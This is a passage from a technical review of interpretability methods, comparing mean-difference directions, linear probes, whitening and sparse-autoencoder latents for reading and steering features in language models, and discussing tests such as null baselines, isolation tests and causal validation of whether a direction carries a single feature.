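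Pairs that differ in only one feature are hard to write. Replacing "dog" with "cat" removes one feature and adds another, so the difference is w_dog − w_cat. In the three-direction example, swapping feature 1 for feature 2 gives w1 − w2 = (1.5, −0.866), which is 30 degrees from w1. Deleting "dog" without replacing it changes the sentence's length and grammar. These unintended differences recur in every pair, so averaging over more pairs of the same kind doesn't remove them.

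Varying the substitute brings the mean difference closer to w_dog. If the animals' directions are perpendicular and equally long, the angle between the two is 45 degrees with one substitute, 18 degrees with ten and 6 degrees with a hundred. But because the substitutes are all animals, the pairs also cancel any general "animal" feature. If the substitutes were furniture, that feature would remain and the result would be close to w_dog + w_animal. The choice of substitutes therefore determines how much of a feature hierarchy ends up in the direction, much as the sparsity objective does for a dictionary.

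### Reading a feature and writing it

Even with balanced classes, a regression probe generally doesn't return w_i. In the earlier example of two overlapping features, "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). If "happy" is equally common with and without "cat", the difference between the class means is (1, 0). Reading along that vector would add 0.6 to the "cat" score whenever "happy" is present. Least-squares regression instead finds the earlier readout (1, −0.75), which gives zero for "happy".

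A feature's *write direction*, w_i, is the vector it adds to the activation, which the mean difference estimates. A *read direction* is a vector whose inner product with the activation estimates the feature's value. A regression probe estimates a read direction, and its weights tilt away from w_i to cancel interference from other features. The weights align with w_i when the features don't overlap and the noise is equally strong in all directions.

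When there are more features than dimensions, a read direction can usually cancel only part of the interference. The table continues the confounded three-direction example, with classes of equal size. Each vector is rescaled to give a reading of 1 for feature 1.

| Direction used for reading | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1: (1, 0) | 1 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Mean difference: (1, 0.43) | 1 | −0.13 | −0.88 |
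| Fisher discriminant: (1, 0.30) | 1 | −0.24 | −0.76 |

The discriminant allows more interference from feature 3 because that feature varies less within the classes. The discriminant lies 17 degrees from w1. By Fisher's criterion, w1 separates the classes worst of the three directions, so high accuracy can indicate that a probe has moved away from the feature's own direction.

Confounding can change the mean difference without changing the regression direction. Suppose that "happy" is active on 50% of inputs with "cat" and 10% of inputs without it. The regression still returns (1, −0.75), because "happy" also varies within each class, so the regression can separate their effects. The mean difference becomes (1.24, 0.32), about 14 degrees from "cat". Multiplying a read direction by the covariance of the activations is a standard way to turn it into a write direction. *Do Probing and Steering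 Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) shows that for the Fisher discriminant this gives the mean difference, which still includes the confounder. Recovering (1, 0) also requires labels for "happy", so that one can compare inputs with and without "cat" that have the same label for "happy".

Using a read direction to write has side effects. Adding (0.64, −0.48), which is parallel to the "cat" readout, raises "cat" by 1 but also lowers "happy" by 0.6. Adding (1, 0) raises "cat" by 1 and does not change "happy".

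Sadeghi and Becker tested whether this difference matters in language models. They used a family of directions,

a_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹δ,

where I is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives the mean difference, and lowering λ moves the direction towards the discriminant. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random one without it. For *steering*, they added each direction to the activations and measured the change in the model's behaviour, with the strength set so that every direction disturbed predictions on neutral sentences equally.

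In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, the best directions for steering lay closer to the mean difference than the best directions for detection did, both for truthfulness and for the sentiment of reviews. This pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, though the criterion required only that the range of good steering directions lie at or beyond the range of good probing directions. The steering and detection directions were less clearly separate for a third concept, whether the model lacks a correct answer.

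For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference, but the gain shrank or vanished when the texts used for probing and steering were matched. This supports the distinction between reading and writing, but does not show that the mean difference has a single source. Reviews that differ in sentiment probably differ in several related features, and adding all of them might steer better than adding one.

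### Whitening and the choice of inner product

The angles in these examples depend on the coordinates of activation space. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) starts with a network whose next step multiplies h by a matrix V. Replacing h with Dh and V with VD⁻¹, for any invertible D, doesn't change the output. The write directions become Dw_i, and a read direction a becomes (D⁻¹)ᵀa because a · h must stay the same.

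Doubling the vertical coordinate in the three-direction example moves the confounded mean difference from 23 to 41 degrees away from w1, though it is still w1 + 0.4 w2. Changing coordinates therefore doesn't affect whether a direction has a single source, but it can change the cosine similarity used to measure how close the direction is to a single-source one. Changing coordinates with a matrix D has the same effect on angles as keeping the original coordinates and replacing the ordinary inner product u · v with uᵀGv, where G = DᵀD.

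Cain applied such changes to two small trained image classifiers. Their predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarities between activations changed by 0.13 on average in one network and 0.05 in the other. The average overlap score was 0.72 in both, so each activation kept about eight of its ten nearest neighbours. He changed the input of a final linear layer. A transformer's coordinates are less arbitrary, because it normalises the length of its activations between layers and its weights can't absorb an arbitrary D across that step.

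*Whitening* sets D = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance of the activations, so that the activations have variance 1 along every direction. In whitened coordinates, the mean difference and the Fisher discriminant are parallel, because the first transforms as a write direction and the second as a read direction. Converting their shared direction back to the original coordinates gives δ if it is treated as a write direction, but a vector parallel to Σ⁻¹δ if it is treated as a read direction.

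Standardising, which divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, requires the same care. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* fits logistic regression to standardised activations. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* converts such weights to the original coordinates by dividing them by the standard deviations. A mean difference computed after standardising must be multiplied by the standard deviations instead.

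Whitening doesn't reveal the true angles between features either. The directions for "cat" and "happy" are 53 degrees apart. Whitening makes them perpendicular if the features are uncorrelated, but puts them 116 degrees apart if half of the inputs are cats and "happy" occurs with 50% of cats and 10% of other inputs. The new angle depends only on the correlation between the features. In superposition, whitening cannot make all the directions perpendicular, because there are more directions than dimensions.

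Sadeghi and Becker had to follow the two transformation rules when moving directions between language models. They fitted one linear map from model A's activations to model B's and another in reverse. They passed steering directions through the forward map and probes through the transpose of the reverse map. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. Transferred mean differences kept a smaller share of their steering effect in 11 of 12 cases. The cases were six ordered pairs of models, each tested on truthfulness and sentiment, and nine of the 12 were inconclusive under the thresholds set in advance.

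### Probes compared with SAE latents

An SAE's decoder directions are write directions and its encoder directions are read directions, so one can compare its latents with probes on both detection and steering. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) did this for 500 concepts at each of two layers in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took the concepts from automatic descriptions of SAE latents and generated 144 labelled training examples for each. A language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The table gives averages over the four layers.

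| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE latent that supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Classifier on word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The linear probe detected concepts as well as the mean difference did but steered less than half as well, which fits the distinction between reading and writing. For SAEs, choosing the latent by its performance on the labelled examples closed about nine tenths of the detection gap, so most of that gap came from descriptions that didn't match their latents. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions explain at least part of the SAEs' weak results. Choosing latents by labels did not improve steering,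 however.

The training data also contained confounders. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with each concept, while the Gemma model wrote those without it. The positive examples came from one genre per concept, and the negative examples from a mixture of text, code and mathematics. The mean differences should therefore include directions for writing style and genre, by the formula for δ. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, although some of that must come from the concepts' own vocabulary. The benchmark measures how useful the directions are for its tasks, and a direction that mixes a concept with style or genre can still be useful for them.

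Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark underestimated SAEs. They matched latents of Gemma-2-9B SAEs to the tags users gave posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, and kept up to 50 matches per forum. They also dropped latents with little estimated effect on the output, which made only a modest difference. For several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as *LoRA*, a light form of fine-tuning that averaged 0.615 in AxBench, but prompting still did better.

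The two sets of results are compatible. Wu and colleagues chose the concepts first, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which they found a well-matched latent. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, so the new concepts were probably easier. The results show that an SAE contains some latents that steer well, but someone who needs a particular concept may not find one for it.

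Kantamneni and colleagues compared detection on a wider range of tasks. They assembled 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence implies another. They used the activations of Gemma-2-9B at the last token. Their SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the classes. The baselines used the activations directly and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

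To imitate a researcher choosing a method, they picked whichever did best on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and test accuracy was slightly lower than without SAE probes among the options. Adding SAE probes didn't help on average with few examples or unbalanced classes either. In a direct comparison, SAE probes were no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

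A probing method can seem better than it is when the baseline is weak. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but the figure fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use all tokens.

On eight datasets with altered inputs, SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. One task was to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single latent achieved an AUROC of 0.99 on the English test sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because it responded to the English phrase. The English examples alone were not enough to tell whether the latent responded to the phrase or to its meaning.

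Some SAEs do keep nearly all the information that a probe needs. In the text-to-speech model, from layer 8 onwards, probes on SAE latents scored close to probes on the raw activations, which had an AUROC above 0.99 for laughter, emotion and accent. None of these detection scores measures whether a direction has a single source, because a probe can score highly by combining several features.

If researchers already know the relevant properties, they can also use labels to build a whole dictionary. Shi and colleagues describe how Makelov and colleagues did this for a narrow task in which GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. Makelov and colleagues reconstructed each activation as the overall mean plus one offset per attribute. Each offset is the average activation with that attribute minus the overall mean. This dictionary preserved the model's behaviour on the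 task. SAEs trained on the task's data did almost as well, and those trained on general text did worse. However, the general-text SAEs had received less tuning.

### What labels cannot find

A probe tests only for a property that someone has named, so it will miss features nobody has thought of, which an unsupervised dictionary may find. The named property also may not be one of the network's features. Suppose a layer stores ten equally common dog breeds along perpendicular directions and has no general "dog" feature. The mean difference for "dog" is then the average of the ten directions. This average detects dogs, but it lies about 72 degrees from each breed's direction.

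Other properties do not affect the class means. Suppose a sentiment feature is +1 for praise, −1 for criticism and 0 for neutral text, and praise and criticism are equally common. For the label "expresses an opinion", the feature averages zero in both classes, so the difference in means does not reveal it. No linear threshold separates the classes cleanly, but the magnitude of the activation's component along the sentiment direction separates them perfectly.

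A successful probe also does not show that the network uses the property the probe detects. Many properties are linearly readable even from the activations of random networks, so evidence of use has to come from interventions on the activations. Shi and colleagues cite work by Gurnee and colleagues as an example. Gurnee and colleagues found individual neurons that detect French text. Switching off one such neuron increased the loss by 8% in a 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion parameters.

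## Testing whether a direction carries one feature

No method guarantees that the directions it returns on real activations are single-source. The evidence has to come from testing the direction itself, and most of the common tests measure something other than whether it is single-source. Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels.

1. Representation: some decoder predicts the feature from the activation better than a guess that ignores the activation.
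2. Accessibility: a stated kind of decoder, such as a linear one, reads the feature to a stated accuracy.
3. Identification: the feature's direction w_i is known, up to order, sign and scale.
4. Functional substitution: the network behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation.
5. Causal deployment: changing the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route.
6. Mechanistic faithfulness: the account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to.

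Calling a direction single-source is a claim of identification. A claim at one level doesn't necessarily imply the claim at the level below. A direction that mixes several features can still change behaviour reliably, and the correct direction for a single feature may have no effect on the output.

### Comparison with known features

In artificial data, the experimenter knows the true directions and can compute each candidate's cosine similarity with them. If a candidate has similarity c with a true direction, a share 1 − c² of its squared length is orthogonal to that direction, which is 19% at a similarity of 0.9 and 51% at 0.7. The baseline similarity expected by chance depends on the dimension. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest one to a given feature typically has a similarity of about 0.34. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest typically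 has a similarity of only about 0.09.

Good reconstruction can't replace this comparison. In the three-direction example, −w1, −w2 and −w3 also reconstruct every activation, but the closest of them to w1 is 60 degrees away. Larger dictionaries allow even more such alternatives. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, most SAEs reconstructed the artificial data fairly well but missed nearly all the features. There are about 5 × 10⁵¹ ways to choose the 20 or so latents that reconstruct each vector of 100 numbers in that data.

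For a trained network, researchers can only compare a candidate direction with another estimate, such as a probe direction or a latent from a second training run, and that estimate may have the same errors.

### The isolation test

On single-source inputs for feature i, the activations minus the offset lie along w_i, apart from noise. This suggests a test that doesn't require knowing any directions in advance.

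1. Gather inputs on which the candidate seems to act alone.
2. Subtract b from their activations and put the results in the columns of a matrix X.
3. Find the direction v and the values a for which vaᵀ is closest to X, and compute the share of the total squared length that this one dimension explains.
4. Check that the share is close to 100%, and that v is parallel to the candidate.

Psychologists make the same assumption when they explain a table of test answers by a single ability. *Refactor Analysis* (2026) points out that they usually test it on correlations computed from the table rather than on the table itself. Similarly, an average over all inputs can hide a second feature present on only a few, so one should also check what remains of each activation after accounting for the first feature.

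Suitable inputs are hard to find. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that about 21 latents are active on a typical well-reconstructed activation. The strongest supplies about 49% of the total latent activation and the second about 10%. The latents also overlap, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18 to the strongest and 0.29 to one another. If we take these averages at face value, a typical activation lies roughly 25 degrees from the direction of its strongest latent. An SAE can also miss features, so its code doesn't reliably show which ones are present.

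With matched pairs, one can run the test on the differences between their activations instead of searching for isolated inputs. One can also remove the other features by calculation, as Engels and colleagues did by keeping only one group of latents in the reconstruction. This can show whether a group of latents spans a line, a plane or something larger, but it is uninformative for a single latent, because the latent's contribution always lies along its own decoder direction.

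A mixture of features can pass the isolation test. Suppose two features with perpendicular directions are both active on every chosen input, with independent values spread evenly between 1 and 2. One dimension then explains 98% of the squared length, although it lies 45 degrees from both features. Subtracting the mean of the chosen activations instead of b reveals the mixture, because the best single dimension then explains only half of what is left. Activations from a single source would still lie on a line after this step, provided the feature's value varies. Circular features can also pass, since one dimension explains about 98% of the squared length when a latent covers a 30-degree arc of the circle.

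Both versions of the test fail if features 1 and 2 always have equal values. The points then lie exactly on a line whether one subtracts b or the mean, so the candidate w1 + w2 gets a perfect result. As with dictionary learning, distinguishing the features requires inputs in which they differ, such as texts written for the purpose. If they never differed in the network's training data either, there may have been no benefit to storing two features, and w1 + w2 might be the right answer.

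### Null baselines

A direction's test score is hard to interpret without knowing how a direction that carries no feature would score. In an experiment described by Shi and colleagues, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked people to look for a common pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a direction in the language model BERT. People found a pattern for 80% of BERT's coordinates and 82% of random directions, but only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. The top examples for most directions resemble one another, so a convincing description of a direction is weak evidence that it differs from a random one.

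In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues applied the idea to whole dictionaries. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three controls. In the first, the decoder directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. In the second, they fixed the decoder directions at random values drawn to match the covariance of the activations. In the third, they fixed the encoder and trained the rest of the SAE. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, averaged over three runs.

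| SAE | Variance explained | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The probe columns give the accuracy of classifiers for labelled concepts such as sentiment or profession, where guessing scores 0.5. For the editing score, Korznikov and colleagues moved selected latent values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The score averages how often the intended fact changed (Paris is now in Japan) and how often other facts stayed the same (people there still speak French). They also had a language model describe 200 latents and predict from each description which texts would activate the latent. Its accuracy was 0.90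 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the one kept near its random start.

These results undermine the inference from high scores to correct directions, but they don't show that training achieves nothing. The abstract says the controls "match" trained SAEs, with scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, but the two control scores come from different controls. Trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. As Shi and colleagues note, each control keeps some trained parts. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder is still trained, and probes use the encoder's output.

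Latents in the near-random control can still turn partway toward a feature. A similarity of 0.8 lets a latent turn 37 degrees from its starting direction, so one that starts perpendicular to a feature can end with a similarity of 0.6 to it. The rest of its direction would be random and nearly unrelated to any other feature, so the latent could be a noisy but useful detector of this one. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to reach a given feature's exact direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. Both points count against using these scores to identify directions, since a latent about 50 degrees from the nearest feature could do well on them.

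The editing scores are informative only at this layer. At layer 19, and in Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs and controls all scored close to 0.5. An edit that changes nothing would also score 0.5, because it never changes the intended fact and always preserves the others. However, Shi and colleagues report that trained SAEs did markedly better than one with a frozen decoder in a more specific test, where Makelov and colleagues used a few latent edits to control which name GPT-2 Small chose in a sentence.

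One can also randomise the network instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs had similar reconstruction and description scores to SAEs trained on the real models. Even a random network passes on information about its input words, so latents can have clear descriptions without reflecting anything the network learned. Tests with a precise reference are harder for SAEs trained on random networks to pass. Shi and colleagues summarise work on a transformer trained on chess moves, in which the best SAEs scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 for SAEs trained on a random transformer.

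### Interventions and off-target effects

One can test a candidate unit vector v by adding αv to the activation h, or by subtracting (v · (h − b))v to remove the component along v. If v carries only "dog", the output should change only where it concerns dogs. Shi and colleagues recommend measuring the intended change at several strengths, along with the effects on general ability and on behaviour that should stay the same. AxBench's steering score does not explicitly test for unrelated concepts.

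Adding or removing a direction can change the readouts of other features even when the direction is exactly right, because feature directions overlap. These *off-target effects* therefore don't prove that a direction is mixed. In the three-direction example, if feature 2 is active at value 1, adding w1 lowers its inner-product readout from 1 to 1/2. If only feature 3 is active, at value 1, removing the component along w1 lowers the readout of feature 3 from 1 to 0.75, even though feature 1 is absent. A candidate's off-target effects therefore have to be compared with those expected from overlap alone.

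An intervention that appears to change only the expected behaviour also does not prove that a direction carries one feature. The tester may not have measured the behaviour that a second feature affects, or later layers may not use that feature in the tested contexts. A mixture of features may even steer the model better than a single feature, as with the sentiment of reviews.

A small part of a vector may be responsible for most of its effect, as Gurnee and colleagues found in a 2026 experiment described by Shi and colleagues. They computed a vector for each concept by averaging activations on prompts about it and subtracting the average for a hundred other concepts. They isolated the part of each vector built from 16 directions chosen for their effect on the words the model produces. This part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance of a typical concept vector. Swapping it between two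 concepts put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. Researchers would therefore have learned almost nothing about the larger part from a successful intervention with the whole vector. But the experiment used a proprietary model and has no known replication, and it measured the kind of effect the 16 directions were chosen to have.

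### From geometry to causal effect

Two latents can be similar in their directions, in the inputs that activate them, or in their effects on the output. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) defines a separate cosine similarity for each. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests how well a good match in direction predicts the other two kinds of similarity.

Bal trained the kind of toy model that Elhage and colleagues used, with 32 features, eight dimensions and each feature absent 95% of the time. The model represented the 22 most important features and dropped the rest. He then trained two TopK SAEs on its activations, each with 128 latents: a good one with four active latents per input and a degraded one with 13. For each of the 22 features, he took the latent whose decoder direction had the largest absolute cosine similarity with the feature's direction,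 and applied three tests.

1. Activity: present the feature alone and record how often the matched latent is active.
2. Ablation: on the same inputs, set the latent to zero and divide the drop in the model's output for that feature by the average change in the other outputs.
3. Steering: on inputs without the feature, force the latent on and compute the same ratio for the rise.

Bal calls a latent *causally inert* if it is never active when its matched feature is present. Setting it to zero then changes nothing.

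| | Good SAE | Degraded SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Features with a similarity of at least 0.90 | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Of these, matched latent inert | 2 | 3 |
| Median ablation ratio | 133.8 | 68.3 |
| Median steering ratio | 37.7 | 16.9 |

The inert matches had some of the highest similarities, up to 0.9998. They all came from pairs of features that the toy model had stored in almost exactly opposite directions. One latent in the good SAE was active whenever feature 1 was present and never for feature 8, which points the opposite way, but it was the best match for both because the comparison ignored sign. Forcing this latent to a negative value, which it never takes on its own, raised feature 8's output 310 times as much as the average of the others. The latent therefore lay on the correct line through the origin for feature 8 and could be used to steer that feature, but not to detect it.

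A signed comparison would have rejected these matches without any intervention. Another latent might also point towards feature 8 with slightly lower similarity. The five cases are therefore mainly a warning against unsigned matching. There is less evidence that a latent with the right direction and sign can be inert. One such match, with a similarity of 0.92, was never active in an earlier run. Another, also at 0.92, was inert when Bal ran the audit on Windows but not on Linux, because tiny rounding differences affected whether it was among the 13 largest latents.

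The abstract's claim that up to 77% of the features that pass the 0.90 threshold are inert is misleading. The figure comes from the earlier run of the degraded SAE, in which 17 of the 22 best matches, counted regardless of similarity, were inert. Bal identifies only one of the 17 as above the threshold, but Shi and colleagues repeat the figure as if all 22 had passed. Although the two runs shared settings, an average of 11% of features passed the threshold in the earlier run's degraded SAEs, compared with 82% in the later run. Bal attributes the changed counts to training that ended at different weights.

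He also audited a public SAE for GPT-2 Small at one layer, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. He used the mean difference between the positive and negative prompts as a proxy for the true direction and lowered the threshold to 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and one of the seven matched latents was inert. With so few cases, the true share of inert latents could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%. The median ablation ratio was only 1.63, so removing a typical matched latent affected its own concept little more than the others. One latent was the best match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. That latent may have several meanings, but with only eight prompts per class, the mean differences could also share confounders.

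The audit is small, with one training run per SAE in the main results, and the toy tests present only one feature at a time. But it shows that an SAE can find a feature's line without having a latent that detects and controls the feature. In the good SAE, all 22 features passed the geometric test, but only 20 also had an active latent.

### A candidate that mixes two features

Suppose someone proposes the tilted direction from the earlier hedging example, v = 0.87 w_dog + 0.48 w_park, as the direction for "dog". In that example, "dog" is active on 10% of inputs, "park" on 5%, and both on 4%. The two features have perpendicular directions and a value of 1 when active, and there is no offset or noise. The table compares v with the correct direction.

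| Test | Mixed direction v | Correct direction w_dog | Does it reveal the mixture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with the known feature | 0.87 | 1 | only with a threshold above 0.87 |
| Squared length reconstructed | 81% | 67% | no, the mixture does better |
| Detection of dog texts | perfect | perfect | no |
| Isolation test on the inputs with the highest readings | one dimension explains 100%, 16 degrees from v | one dimension explains 86%, 27 degrees from w_dog | no, the mixture does better |
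| Isolation test on dog texts without parks | line is 29 degrees from v | line is parallel to w_dog | yes |
| Adding the direction until "dog" rises by 1 | "park" rises by 0.55 | "park" stays the same | yes, if one measures "park" |

The first isolation test fails because it selects inputs by their readings along the candidate direction it is testing. Readings along the candidate v are 1.36 for dogs in parks, 0.87 for other dogs and 0.48 for parks without dogs, so the highest readings all come from texts with both features, whose activations lie on a single line. The correct direction gives every dog text a reading of 1, so its sample includes dogs with and without parks, and their activations span two dimensions.

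Null baselines don't reveal that v is a mixture either, because v detects dogs much better than a random direction does, and its top examples are easier to describe. Retraining the dictionary with another seed would probably return the same mixture.

Both tests that reveal the mixture require someone to suspect that parks are involved. Inputs with middling readings can prompt that suspicion. A text with neither feature reads 0, but one with a park and no dog reads 0.48. These park-only texts make up only 1% of inputs and never appear among the top examples, so finding them requires sampling across the whole range of readings.
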